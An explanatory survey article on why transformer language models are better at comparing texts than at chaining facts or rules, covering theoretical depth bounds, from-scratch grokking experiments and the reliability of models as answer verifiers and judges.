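# Multi-step logical reasoning and text comparison in large language models, and their use as verifiers

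## What comparison, multi-step inference and verification mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which words come next. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. People use these models to produce answers and, increasingly, to check them. For example, a teacher might have a model grade homework against a marking scheme, or a mathematician might ask one whether a proof has a gap. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a given answer, step or proof is correct.

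Verification draws on comparison and multi-step inference, which researchers study separately. Comparison means looking up two items separately and judging how they relate, such as whether they are the same, whether they are consistent, or which is larger. Multi-step inference, also called composition, means chaining facts or rules so that the result of one step is the input to the next. Language models have a reputation for being good at comparison and bad at multi-step inference. If the reputation is accurate, one can trust a model to match an answer to an answer key but not to follow an argument.

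### How a model gets from text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each part of this design. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed sequence of layers.

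Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For the token at a given position, it computes how much weight to put on that token and each earlier one, then adds to the current list a weighted sum of the information those tokens carry. If the name "Mara" occurs twice in a passage, attention carries information from the first occurrence to the second. The feed-forward block works on each position alone. Researchers often describe it as a memory of keys and values, in which a pattern in the list switches on certain units and each of those units adds its own content.

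After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. This whole run, which produces one token, is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model runs repeatedly, each time with the new token added to the text. Within a single pass of a standard model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so an earlier layer cannot use what a later one computes. This limits how many steps that depend on each other can fit into one pass.

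Writing down intermediate steps gets around the limit. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) named the practice and defined a chain of thought as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" that leads to the answer. Once the model has written a step, that step is part of the input to the next pass and is available from the first layer onward. A problem with more steps also gets more passes, and so more computation.

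The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the model works out the steps inside forward passes and writes only the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account of what goes on inside its own model, uses the question of which city is the capital of the state where Dallas is located. If a model immediately replies "Austin", the reply alone does not show whether it memorised the answer to that question or got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing "Texas".

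It also matters where the facts come from. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training and stores in its weights, from contextual knowledge, which is in the text it receives when used. The two can conflict, and researchers sometimes create such conflicts deliberately. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses a prompt stating that Paris is the capital of Italy, then tests whether the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy" or "France".

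In multi-step reasoning, a model can use attention to read facts in the prompt, but it has to retrieve stored facts from its weights. When it chains two stored facts, it needs the result of the first retrieval to find the second. A model that can state each atomic fact (a single fact, not combined with any other) may therefore still fail to combine them. Researchers measure this shortfall as the compositionality gap.

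### One text, three claims

Take a short text:

> Ilse is a contractor on Site A. Every contractor on Site A reports to Mara. Everyone who reports to Mara needs a permit.

And three claims about it:

1. Ilse works on Site A as a contractor.
2. Ilse reports to Mara.
3. Ilse needs a permit.

Claim 1 rewords the opening sentence, so checking it only requires finding that sentence and comparing the two. The text doesn't state Claim 2, but the claim follows from applying the rule about contractors, which covers Ilse, once. Claim 3 depends on the rule about permits, which covers people who report to Mara, and a reader can only infer that Ilse is one of them from the rule about contractors. The reader therefore has to apply the contractor rule first and use its result to apply the permit rule, which is called composition.

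Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built a large set of problems of this form. Each problem gives some invented facts and rules in plain English and asks whether a statement is true or false. Every provable statement is labelled with the depth of its shallowest proof. Depth 0 means lookup, like claim 1. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" has depth 2, the same as Ilse's permit.

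Other tests chain facts and leave the rules unstated, and these usually count hops, one for each fact in the chain. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give the example of Barack's wife being Michelle and Michelle being born in 1964, which together give the birth year of Barack's wife. They write the general pattern as

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

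where h is the starting entity (Barack), r₁ and r₂ are relations (wife, year of birth), t is the answer, and b is the bridge entity: Michelle, the result of the first hop and the starting point of the second. The question never mentions b. (The term "bridge entity" goes back to Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, a collection of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Their illustration was the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead, where the bridge is Thom Yorke.)

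A model can be asked whether the text agrees with each of the three claims about Ilse. The question is worded the same way each time and the right answer is always yes, but one claim needs no inference, another needs one, and the last needs two in sequence. A comparison task can therefore require inference even when nothing in its form shows it. A good score on "judging whether texts agree" could come from a test full of paraphrases, which need no inference, or from a test full of claims like the one about the permit, which do.

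Researchers call this task entailment verification. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as sorting pairs of a premise and a hypothesis into "support" and "not support". It also distinguishes the pairs by what they require. Some need at most one simple step, such as a substitution or the handling of a negation, and some need several steps. Others depend on knowledge that the premise lacks. For example, one premise describes Brian De Palma only as an American film director and screenwriter, while the hypothesis says he is an award-winning screenwriter. To accept the hypothesis, a model has to use stored knowledge of his awards.

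A question can also appear to require several steps when a single lookup can answer it, as *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) argues. Suppose the question about our text is "What document does the Site A contractor need?" The text mentions only one document, so a model that returns it will be right without having followed any rule. A correct answer to a multi-step question is evidence of multi-step inference only if the test's designers have ruled out such shortcuts.

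Claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, such as that Ilse has a driving licence, can also cause confusion. Clark and colleagues label such claims false, because they treat anything that cannot be proved as false. Sanyal and colleagues label them "not support", the same label they give to claims that the text contradicts. A verifier's "no" may therefore mean that a claim is wrong or only that it does not follow from the text, and someone relying on the verdict would want to know which.

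### What "comparison" refers to

The literature uses the word for three different tasks, and evidence about one of them does not carry over automatically to the others.

In work on stored knowledge, comparison usually means comparing an attribute of two entities, such as whether Ilse is older than Mara. Wang and colleagues formalise this by saying that entity e₁ stands in the "less than" relation to entity e₂ if e₁'s value for some attribute, v₁, is smaller than e₂'s value for the same attribute, v₂. Comparison takes two lookups, as a two-hop question does, but the lookups are independent. Ilse's age can be found without Mara's, whereas finding the birth year of Barack's wife requires first finding out who she is. The terminology is not settled. Yang and colleagues count comparison questions, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, as multi-hop because answering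 them takes facts from two paragraphs. Wang and colleagues treat comparison and composition as separate kinds of reasoning. A score for "multi-hop reasoning" may therefore partly reflect performance on comparison.

Comparison can also mean judging whether two texts agree, as with the claims about Ilse. Agreement is strict when the texts are paraphrases, because each follows from the other. A looser form is support, which runs in one direction. The text about Site A supports "Ilse needs a permit", but you couldn't infer the text from that claim alone.

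Finally, a model can be asked to choose between two candidate answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes this set-up as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses. Developers widely use such preferences to train and rank models. The function cannot return "neither", even when both answers are wrong. For example, if the question is whom Ilse reports to and what she needs, and the candidates are "Jonas, and a visa" and "Jonas, and a permit", the answer with the permit is better but still wrong.

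Of these tasks, only judging whether texts agree gives a verdict on correctness, and only when one of the texts is trustworthy. If two models' answers agree, both may contain the same mistake. If a model's answer agrees with a reference (a trusted answer, solution or marking scheme), it is correct to the extent that the reference is. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of scoring a judge. A preference test counts how often the judge gives the better of two responses the higher mark. A reference-based test gives the judge a question, a reference and a single response, and counts how often its verdict of correct or incorrect matches that of human annotators.

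A verifier without a reference answer must solve the problem itself or check the reasoning step by step, and either may require composition. A reference often turns the task into comparison, but doesn't necessarily make it easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of problems whose answer is a graph, a network of points and links. Many graphs can look different from the reference and still have the same structure, and establishing that two graphs match can be harder than checking directly that the proposed one solves the problem.

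### Doing it sometimes and doing it reliably

The question "Can language models do multi-step inference?" can be about ability or reliability, and the answers differ. A model has the ability if it ever succeeds at tasks of this kind other than by luck, but it is reliable only if it succeeds every time someone depends on it.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of models in customer-service roles, supplies a measure for each. Run a task n times and count the successes, c. Then, writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n:

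- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is estimated as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Both are then averaged over tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 15 of 20 runs. For k = 4, pass@k is 99.9% and pass^k is 28%, so the model can solve the task but can't be relied on to do so every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of programming agents, similarly treats one success in three trials as a sign of capability and three in three as a sign of reliability.

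Verification ability is hard to measure because a verdict is usually yes or no. Random guessing gets at least one of four attempts right 94% of the time, so pass@k is close to worthless here. Showing that a verifier has any ability requires testing it on many different items, with a known mix of correct and incorrect ones, and getting a score clearly above what guessing would achieve.

Measuring reliability requires testing a model repeatedly, on reworded inputs as well as identical ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords each question several times, then counts how many questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and how many it answers correctly in all of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistent results across runs,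 stability when conditions change, confidence that tracks correctness, and limits on the harm a failure does. Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. This equals 1 for a task the system always gets right or always gets wrong. A verifier that passes the same faulty proof every time is perfectly consistent by this measure, so consistency has to be considered alongside accuracy.

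Accuracy can also mislead. If 90 of 100 submitted answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect answers that a verifier accepts, reveals this problem. Showing that the rate is low requires testing on many incorrect answers. If a verifier's false acceptance rate is p, the probability that it rejects all of n independent incorrect answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A verifier that rejects all 300 incorrect answers in a test could therefore still have a false acceptance rate of about 1%.

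### The claim under test

The claim is that language models reliably judge whether two texts agree but do not reliably chain facts or rules into a conclusion.

The relevant theory concerns how many dependent steps a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out. In experiments with small models trained from scratch, researchers have more control because they invent the facts and decide which ones appear together in training. Other studies test the finished models people use, with and without written reasoning. Studies of models as judges and verifiers come closest to the practical question, but paraphrases and hidden inferences are also easiest to confuse in these studies.

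## What theory says about pairwise comparison and chained steps

Attention works on pairs of positions. From the list of numbers at each position, the model computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To score position j for position i, it multiplies i's query with j's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. With rᵢⱼ for the weight that position i puts on position j, and vⱼ for the value at j, the result at position i is:

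yᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ vⱼ

A layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel. Each score depends on only two positions, so matching one item with another is close to the model's basic operation. A task that involves three items, or an item that another lookup must find first, requires more than this operation.

### Matching pairs and triples

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, made this difference precise with two problems. Each starts from a list of N whole numbers x₁, …, x_N and a fixed number M, and asks a yes-or-no question about every xᵢ in the list:

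- **Match2:** is there an xⱼ in the list such that xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M?
- **Match3:** are there an xⱼ and an xₖ such that xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ is a multiple of M?

With M = 10 and the list 2, 8, 3, 9, the 8 belongs to a pair (8 + 2 = 10) and to a triple (8 + 3 + 9 = 20).

A single attention head can solve Match2 with queries and keys of only three numbers each, however long the list is. The precision those numbers need grows only with the logarithm of M. The construction places the input numbers around a circle, so that the score of i against j is proportional to cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M). The cosine peaks when the sum is a multiple of M, and multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the weight on all other items negligible. The same construction can do the simplest kind of comparison, finding equal items, if you flip the sign of one of the two numbers.

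Match3 is much more expensive. Let m be the length of the queries and keys, p the number of bits in each number, and H the number of heads. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot solve Match3 on long lists if

mpH ≤ cN / log log N

where c is a fixed constant. The product mpH measures how much information a position can take in from the rest of the text in one layer, so the layer has to grow almost in proportion to the list. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers one layer only. That deeper models fail too was a conjecture in the same paper.

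Triples become easy again when the input limits where the matching numbers can be. If xⱼ and xₖ are always neighbours, two layers are enough, because the first can add neighbouring numbers and the second can run pair matching on the sums. If all three numbers lie within K positions of each other, one layer can do it, with queries and keys whose length grows with K log N. Sanford and colleagues suspect that ordinary language mostly has this kind of structure, since a subject, its verb and its object usually stand close together. Triples remain hard when nothing in the text indicates which items belong together.

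Comparing two long texts is also harder than matching two items. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies an idealised class of transformers meant to capture which skills carry over from short inputs to longer ones. When these models process the second half of an input of length N, they can use only about log N bits of information from the first half. Checking that the two halves are identical requires the whole first half, so no model in the class can do it at every length. The theory therefore supports language models' reputation for comparison when they match items, but much less when they must compare long documents symbol by symbol.

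### Why one layer cannot compose two functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition. Its prompt contains sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", which define a function g from people to their mothers, and sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", which define a function f from people to professions. The task is to find the profession of John's mother, f(g(John)). Suppose there are n people and n possible professions.

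The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to work out f(g(x)). All three know x, which is John in this example. Faye and Grace can each write to Xavier but not to each other.

1. Grace tells Xavier that g(x) is Helen. The argument lets her send as much as she likes.
2. Faye doesn't know g, so she has no idea that Helen is the person who matters. Her message has to let Xavier look up anyone.
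3. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and it takes n log₂ n bits to single one out. If Faye sends fewer, two different functions lead to the same message. These functions disagree about at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which profession is right.
4. A head's output is a fraction, with weighted values on top and the sum of the weights below. Both parts split by source into (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′), where F and F′ come from Faye's sentences, G and G′ from Grace's, and X and X′ from the question. Faye can work out F and F′ alone. With H heads, d numbers in each F, one in each F′, and p bits per number, she sends Xavier H(d + 1)p bits.
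5. If the layer always answered correctly, the three could use it to solve their problem with that many bits. By step 3 this is impossible when H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

If the layer falls short by R bits, it gets at least a fraction R / (3n log₂ n) of questions wrong, averaged over random functions. For example, a layer with 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 66,048 bits. It falls short when there are more than about 5,300 people, and with 10,000 people it gets at least about 17% of questions wrong.

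Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to some plain lookups. Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?", and the model has to answer at the last token. One layer fails here too, because the last token holds no information about Einstein when the layer starts. A single layer cannot look something up at a position that does not yet hold the name to look for, so the theorem does not show that two facts are harder than one as such. A second layer solves both problems, since the first can bring "Einstein" or "Helen" to the right position and the second can look up the birthplace or the profession.

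A model can do the independent lookups in a comparison in the same layer. For example, it can look up Ilse's age at her name and Mara's age at hers, then combine them in the next layer. Finding the oldest of twenty people takes no more rounds of lookup than comparing two.

### More layers, longer chains

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such limit for models with several layers that assumes no conjecture. Their task has L steps:

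i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1})

The prompt defines the functions, and the question supplies w₁ to w_L. A model with L layers cannot solve the task if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. A model with L + 1 layers can solve it, and its size needs to grow only as a power of log n. A one-layer model can also solve it if it writes out L intermediate steps.

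The proof depends on causal masking, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The hard prompts define the last function first and put the question at the end. Every step needs part of the question, which is not available at the earlier tokens, so the model cannot combine steps there in advance. In an encoder, a transformer in which every token can draw on every other, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough.

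The bound is extremely weak as a forecast for real models. With a prompt of a million tokens and L = 1, it applies only when Hdp is at most 2.4, but Hdp is 65,536 in the 32-head layer above. The theorem shows that one missing layer can severely limit a model on long enough prompts, but it does not predict failure in any model that people use.

### Eight hops in three rounds

A model can follow eight hops in fewer than eight layers if the facts are in the prompt and it can link them without the question. Suppose P0 reports to P1, P1 to P2, and so on up to P8, and we want the person eight levels above P0. Each person starts by pointing to their boss, except P8, who is at the top and points to itself. In each round of a method called pointer doubling, everyone copies the pointer of the person they currently point to.

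| | P0 points to | P2 points to | P4 points to | P6 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P1 | P3 | P5 | P7 |
| After round 1 | P2 | P4 | P6 | P8 |
| After round 2 | P4 | P6 | P8 | P8 |
| After round 3 | P8 | P8 | P8 | P8 |

The reach doubles each round, so r rounds cover 2ʳ hops, and a thousand hops take ten rounds. Attention suits this method because it updates every position in parallel, and all the copying within a round happens at once.

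In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that transformers can exploit this. Their task uses a string of letters. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to a "b", and a second hop leads from there to "c". A transformer with one head per layer can do k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Causal masking isn't a problem, because every link points backwards and none depends on a question that comes later. When they trained small models on strings of 100 letters, four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8, and six handled up to 16, matching the formula.

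If a person can report to several others, there is no single pointer to copy, and the problem becomes connectivity, which means deciding whether any path leads from s to t. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) handles this by recording, for every pair of points i and j, whether a path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j, written B_ℓ(i, j). B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true exactly when B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some midpoint k. For n points the construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion.

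Those figures cover only depth. The construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens, about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention heads also ignore causal masking, which heads in a standard language model cannot do.

Logical arguments can be even harder, because many rules have more than one premise ("a contractor who has a permit and has passed the safety course may enter"). A doubling step joins two links end to end, but such a rule applies only once all of its premises have been established. Merrill and Sabharwal note that models of logarithmic depth cannot decide what follows from rules of this kind unless NC = P, which would mean that parallel computers could drastically speed up every efficiently solvable problem.

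Doubling also requires each fact to have its own position in the prompt, where it can be combined with the fact it links to. Facts stored in the weights have no such positions, so the results on logarithmic depth give no reason to expect a model to chain them easily. For example, if a model retrieves the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle in layer 20, but the feed-forward block that supplies her birth year is in layer 10, the forward pass has already gone through that block before "Michelle" is available.

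### The conjectures behind the bounds

For realistic model sizes, the claim that depth must grow with the length k of the chain rests on a conjecture. Sanford and colleagues (2024) show that depth must grow with log k if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true. According to this conjecture, a network of computers with small memories needs about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points each.

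*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the standard reasoning about connectivity. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by shallow circuits of simple counting gates, and complexity theorists conjecture that connectivity is outside this class. Peng and colleagues reach a similar limit by considering how much memory a problem requires. They define derivability as the problem of deciding whether a chain of steps, drawn from a list of legal one-step derivations, leads from any of the given starting statements to any of the given goals. No transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem on prompts of every length unless L = NL. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and NL is the class it could solve with the same memory if it also always guessed the right next move.

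AI systems settled several famous conjectures in complexity theory in autumn 2026, so it matters which conjectures these limits depend on. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computation in logarithmic memory. This proof does not decide whether L = NL, because the guesses in NL are lucky rather than random. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, in November. None of the limits above depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP. The one-layer bounds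 and the result of Chen and colleagues rest on no conjecture, so they would hold even if L = NL.

### Written steps and repeated layers

A model can take more serial steps than it has layers if earlier layers can use the results of later ones. Chain of thought passes these results back through the text. Once the model has written "Michelle", layer 10 can supply the birth year in the next pass. A looped transformer has recurrent depth, meaning it runs the same block of layers several times within one pass. In this example, the second run through layer 10 can use layer 20's output from the first.

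Writing out steps and looping differ in how much information they pass to the next step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a written token carries at most 17 bits and adds one new position. A loop passes back the full list of numbers at every position, so all the facts in a prompt can update together. That allows pointer doubling, in which each round doubles the number of hops covered. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log n repetitions are enough for connectivity, while about log n written steps leave a fixed-depth model inside TC⁰. Sanford and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer model needs at least k written tokens to follow k hops unless the layer is very wide. Without that width, a chain of 1,024 hops would take at least 1,024 written tokens, compared with ten rounds of pointer doubling.

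Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes out enough steps. This includes drawing conclusions from rules with several premises, which a transformer probably can't do with only a logarithmic number of loops.

### Checking a proof step by step

Finding a chain of reasoning is a different computation from checking one that is already written. A solution to the derivability problem is a sequence of statements that begins with a permitted start, ends with a goal, and makes a legal move from each statement to the next. Finding such a sequence may take a long search, but checking one only requires testing its start, its end, and each adjacent pair.

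Suppose a written argument says that Ilse is a contractor on Site A, so she reports to Mara, so she needs a permit. A checker can test whether "needs a permit" follows from "reports to Mara" without establishing that she reports to Mara, because another check covers that. If every check passes, the conclusion follows from the premises. A proof of n steps can therefore be verified with n independent local checks. A transformer could in principle run them all at once, in a number of layers that doesn't depend on n, provided each check is simple. If this argument is right, a model that is poor at composition could still be a good verifier, because the proof already chains the steps together and the model only has to make comparisons.

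It works only if the steps are small. Where an author writes "it easily follows that", the checker may have to compose several facts to fill the gap. Length also magnifies errors. If a checker wrongly objects to 1% of good steps, independently of one another, it will reject 63% of sound proofs with 100 steps. And a proof with one bad step gets through whenever the checker misses that step, however well it does on the other 99. (How often models make such mistakes is something only tests can tell.)

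Even a perfect check of a proof's written steps can miss cases and premises that were left out. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives examples from a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. It compares the proof on paper with what is required by Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The paper version needs nᵏ · 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is a constant. This fails for some short inputs (when k = 3, for every n from 2 to 9), so the proof misses a case. The proof also assumes, without saying so, that a computer can evaluate a certain formula quickly. Fortnow had left this out of an earlier write-up as "painfully obviously true", but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

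A complete proof can also establish the wrong theorem. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch warns that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean confirms a different theorem from the one they meant. This became a practical concern when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them, but four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this requires comparing two texts, and checking the steps inside the proof does not help.

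### Worst-case bounds and trained models

The impossibility results concern the hardest inputs or random ones, and real facts are rarely random. If everyone in the prompt is a doctor, Faye can describe f in a few bits and the obstacle disappears. The results can also overestimate what the model can do. Peng and colleagues observe that their proof allows any encoding of a message, while attention can pass on only weighted averages. A real layer may therefore fail with far fewer people than the bound requires.

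The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In one case, training did find something close. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on 100 million sequences to track five objects through a long series of shuffles. For each model size, they recorded n, the length of the longest series on which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. The depth needed was about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so a series twice as long took about five more layers. Widening the model hardly helped, since doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles.

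Results are less encouraging for graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path links two points in a network. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading language models were almost perfect at this task on small networks, and another in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the networks grew. It concludes that a transformer can learn a general method for connectivity, but only from the right training data.

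## Experiments with models trained from scratch

Outsiders don't know what text commercial models were trained on, which makes it hard to use those models to test whether training finds the weights that theory allows. Researchers therefore train new models on small sets of invented facts.

### Composition and comparison in an invented world

Wang and colleagues built one such world to test composition. It has 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The model sees only atomic facts and examples of facts inferred from them, and has to learn the two-hop rule that (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t).

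Wang and colleagues split the atomic facts at random. The in-distribution facts, 95% of the total, appear in the training data both alone and inside two-hop examples, while the other 2,000, the out-of-distribution facts, appear only alone. The main run used 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for every in-distribution fact.

After training, one test uses new combinations of in-distribution facts and another uses combinations of out-of-distribution facts. Someone who knew all the facts and understood the rule would do equally well on both.

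The world for comparison has 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. Here 10% of the facts are out-of-distribution. The rule for "less" is that (e₁, a, v₁), (e₂, a, v₂) and v₁ < v₂ together imply (a, e₁, e₂, less), and the rules for "equal" and "greater" have the same form. If a is age, the three verdicts are "younger", "the same age" and "older".

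The experiments in both worlds use an 8-layer transformer built like OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Every entity and relation is a single token, and the model must produce the answer in one forward pass.

On composition, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, each a weight update based on 512 examples. Its accuracy on new combinations of in-distribution facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Wang and colleagues kept training on the same data, and that accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on out-of-distribution facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

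Comparison also required grokking, but the skill then carried over to out-of-distribution facts.

The delay before the model generalized depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to facts in the training data. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new in-distribution combinations before it had finished learning the training data. Increasing the number of facts while keeping the ratio fixed had no such effect. Larger models needed fewer training steps, but they also failed on out-of-distribution composition.

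### Where the model stores its facts

Wang and colleagues examined the model's intermediate states with two tools to find out why the two tasks differ. One is the logit lens, which converts the list of numbers at one position in a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. If "Michelle" has the highest probability, the list represents Michelle in a readable form.

Causal tracing tests whether the rest of the model uses such a list. The researchers run the model on a question, then on a version with one token replaced so that the answer changes. They then rerun the original question, overwriting one intermediate list with its counterpart from the altered run. If the prediction changes, it depends on that list.

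For a question such as "Barack, wife, year of birth", the trained model works as follows:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the list at the position of "wife" represents Michelle.
2. The list at the position of "year of birth" still represents that relation.
3. The upper layers combine the two and look up Michelle's year of birth.

The third step works only if the upper layers contain Michelle's year of birth. When the model learns that fact only in isolation, it can store it in the lower layers. Training creates a second copy in the upper layers only if some two-hop examples use the fact as their second step, which never happens with out-of-distribution facts. The logit lens supports this explanation. On out-of-distribution questions, layer 5 still represented the right bridge entity, so the model completed the first hop but failed on the second.

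When the trained model compares two values, it looks up both in parallel in the lower layers, and the upper layers only compare them. The model therefore doesn't need a second copy of each fact in the upper layers. Even a fact it has seen only on its own, and never in a comparison, is already stored in the lower layers, where the model looks it up.

The amount a model has to store also explains the grokking. Memorising the training data for composition means storing 38,000 in-distribution facts and 273,600 two-hop results, while a model that chains facts needs at most two copies of each of the 40,000 atomic facts. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero and in the long run favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay did make grokking happen sooner.

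### A search that became a lookup

Wang and colleagues also made the comparison task much harder. They removed the facts about out-of-distribution entities from training and gave only some comparisons between those entities and familiar ones. Suppose Ilse is older than Jonas, Jonas is 40, Petra is 35 and Mara is younger than Petra. Then Ilse is older than Mara, but to work this out the model has to find Jonas and Petra among many candidates. On average, each entity in a question appeared in more than 50 facts, and each linking entity in more than 900.

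The small model reached 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of early 2024, received the facts in their prompts and scored between 11.3% and 37.3%. Guessing would score 33.3%. Both models scored lower when asked to reason in writing. When Gemini reasoned this way with all the facts in its prompt, it concluded in 70.7% of its answers that the question could not be decided.

During its long training, the small model had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons, so it could answer by looking up two values and comparing them, as before, instead of searching for a chain of inferences. This required training on 563,000 facts about this one world, so the result is only weak evidence of what a general-purpose model can do with facts it has just read.

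### An earlier failure at comparison

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that comparison transfers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a 12-layer model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each written in five different wordings. The model could then give the correct date of birth for almost everyone and the correct university major for 98% of them. Allen-Zhu and Li next trained it on comparison questions about some of the people and tested it on comparison questions about the rest.

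| Question | Baseline | Answering directly | Writing both facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose major is "luckier"? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The models behind these scores were trained on questions about 50,000 people. "Luckiness" is an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors. A larger model, trained on 5 million biographies and more than 2.5 million comparison samples, still barely beat chance at comparing luckiness.

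The model also struggled with questions that required no comparison. When asked whether one person was born in an even-numbered month, it was right only 76% of the time after training on 10,000 people, although this takes a single lookup. It struggled to use a stored fact in any way without writing it down first.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the conflict:

- **When the model learns to compare.** Wang and colleagues mixed facts and comparisons from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li taught the facts first, then used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. They added to the token embeddings and to attention's queries and values, but not to the feed-forward blocks. (Retraining all the weights worked even worse.)
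- **How long training lasts.** Allen-Zhu and Li's second stage had 50,000 steps of 48 examples. Wang and colleagues' model also failed at first and succeeded only long after it had learned its training data.
- **How the question is worded.** In Wang and colleagues' format, the attribute comes before both names, so the model can fetch the right value at each name. In "Was Anya born in a later month than Sabrina?", the model reads "Anya" before it knows which attribute matters.

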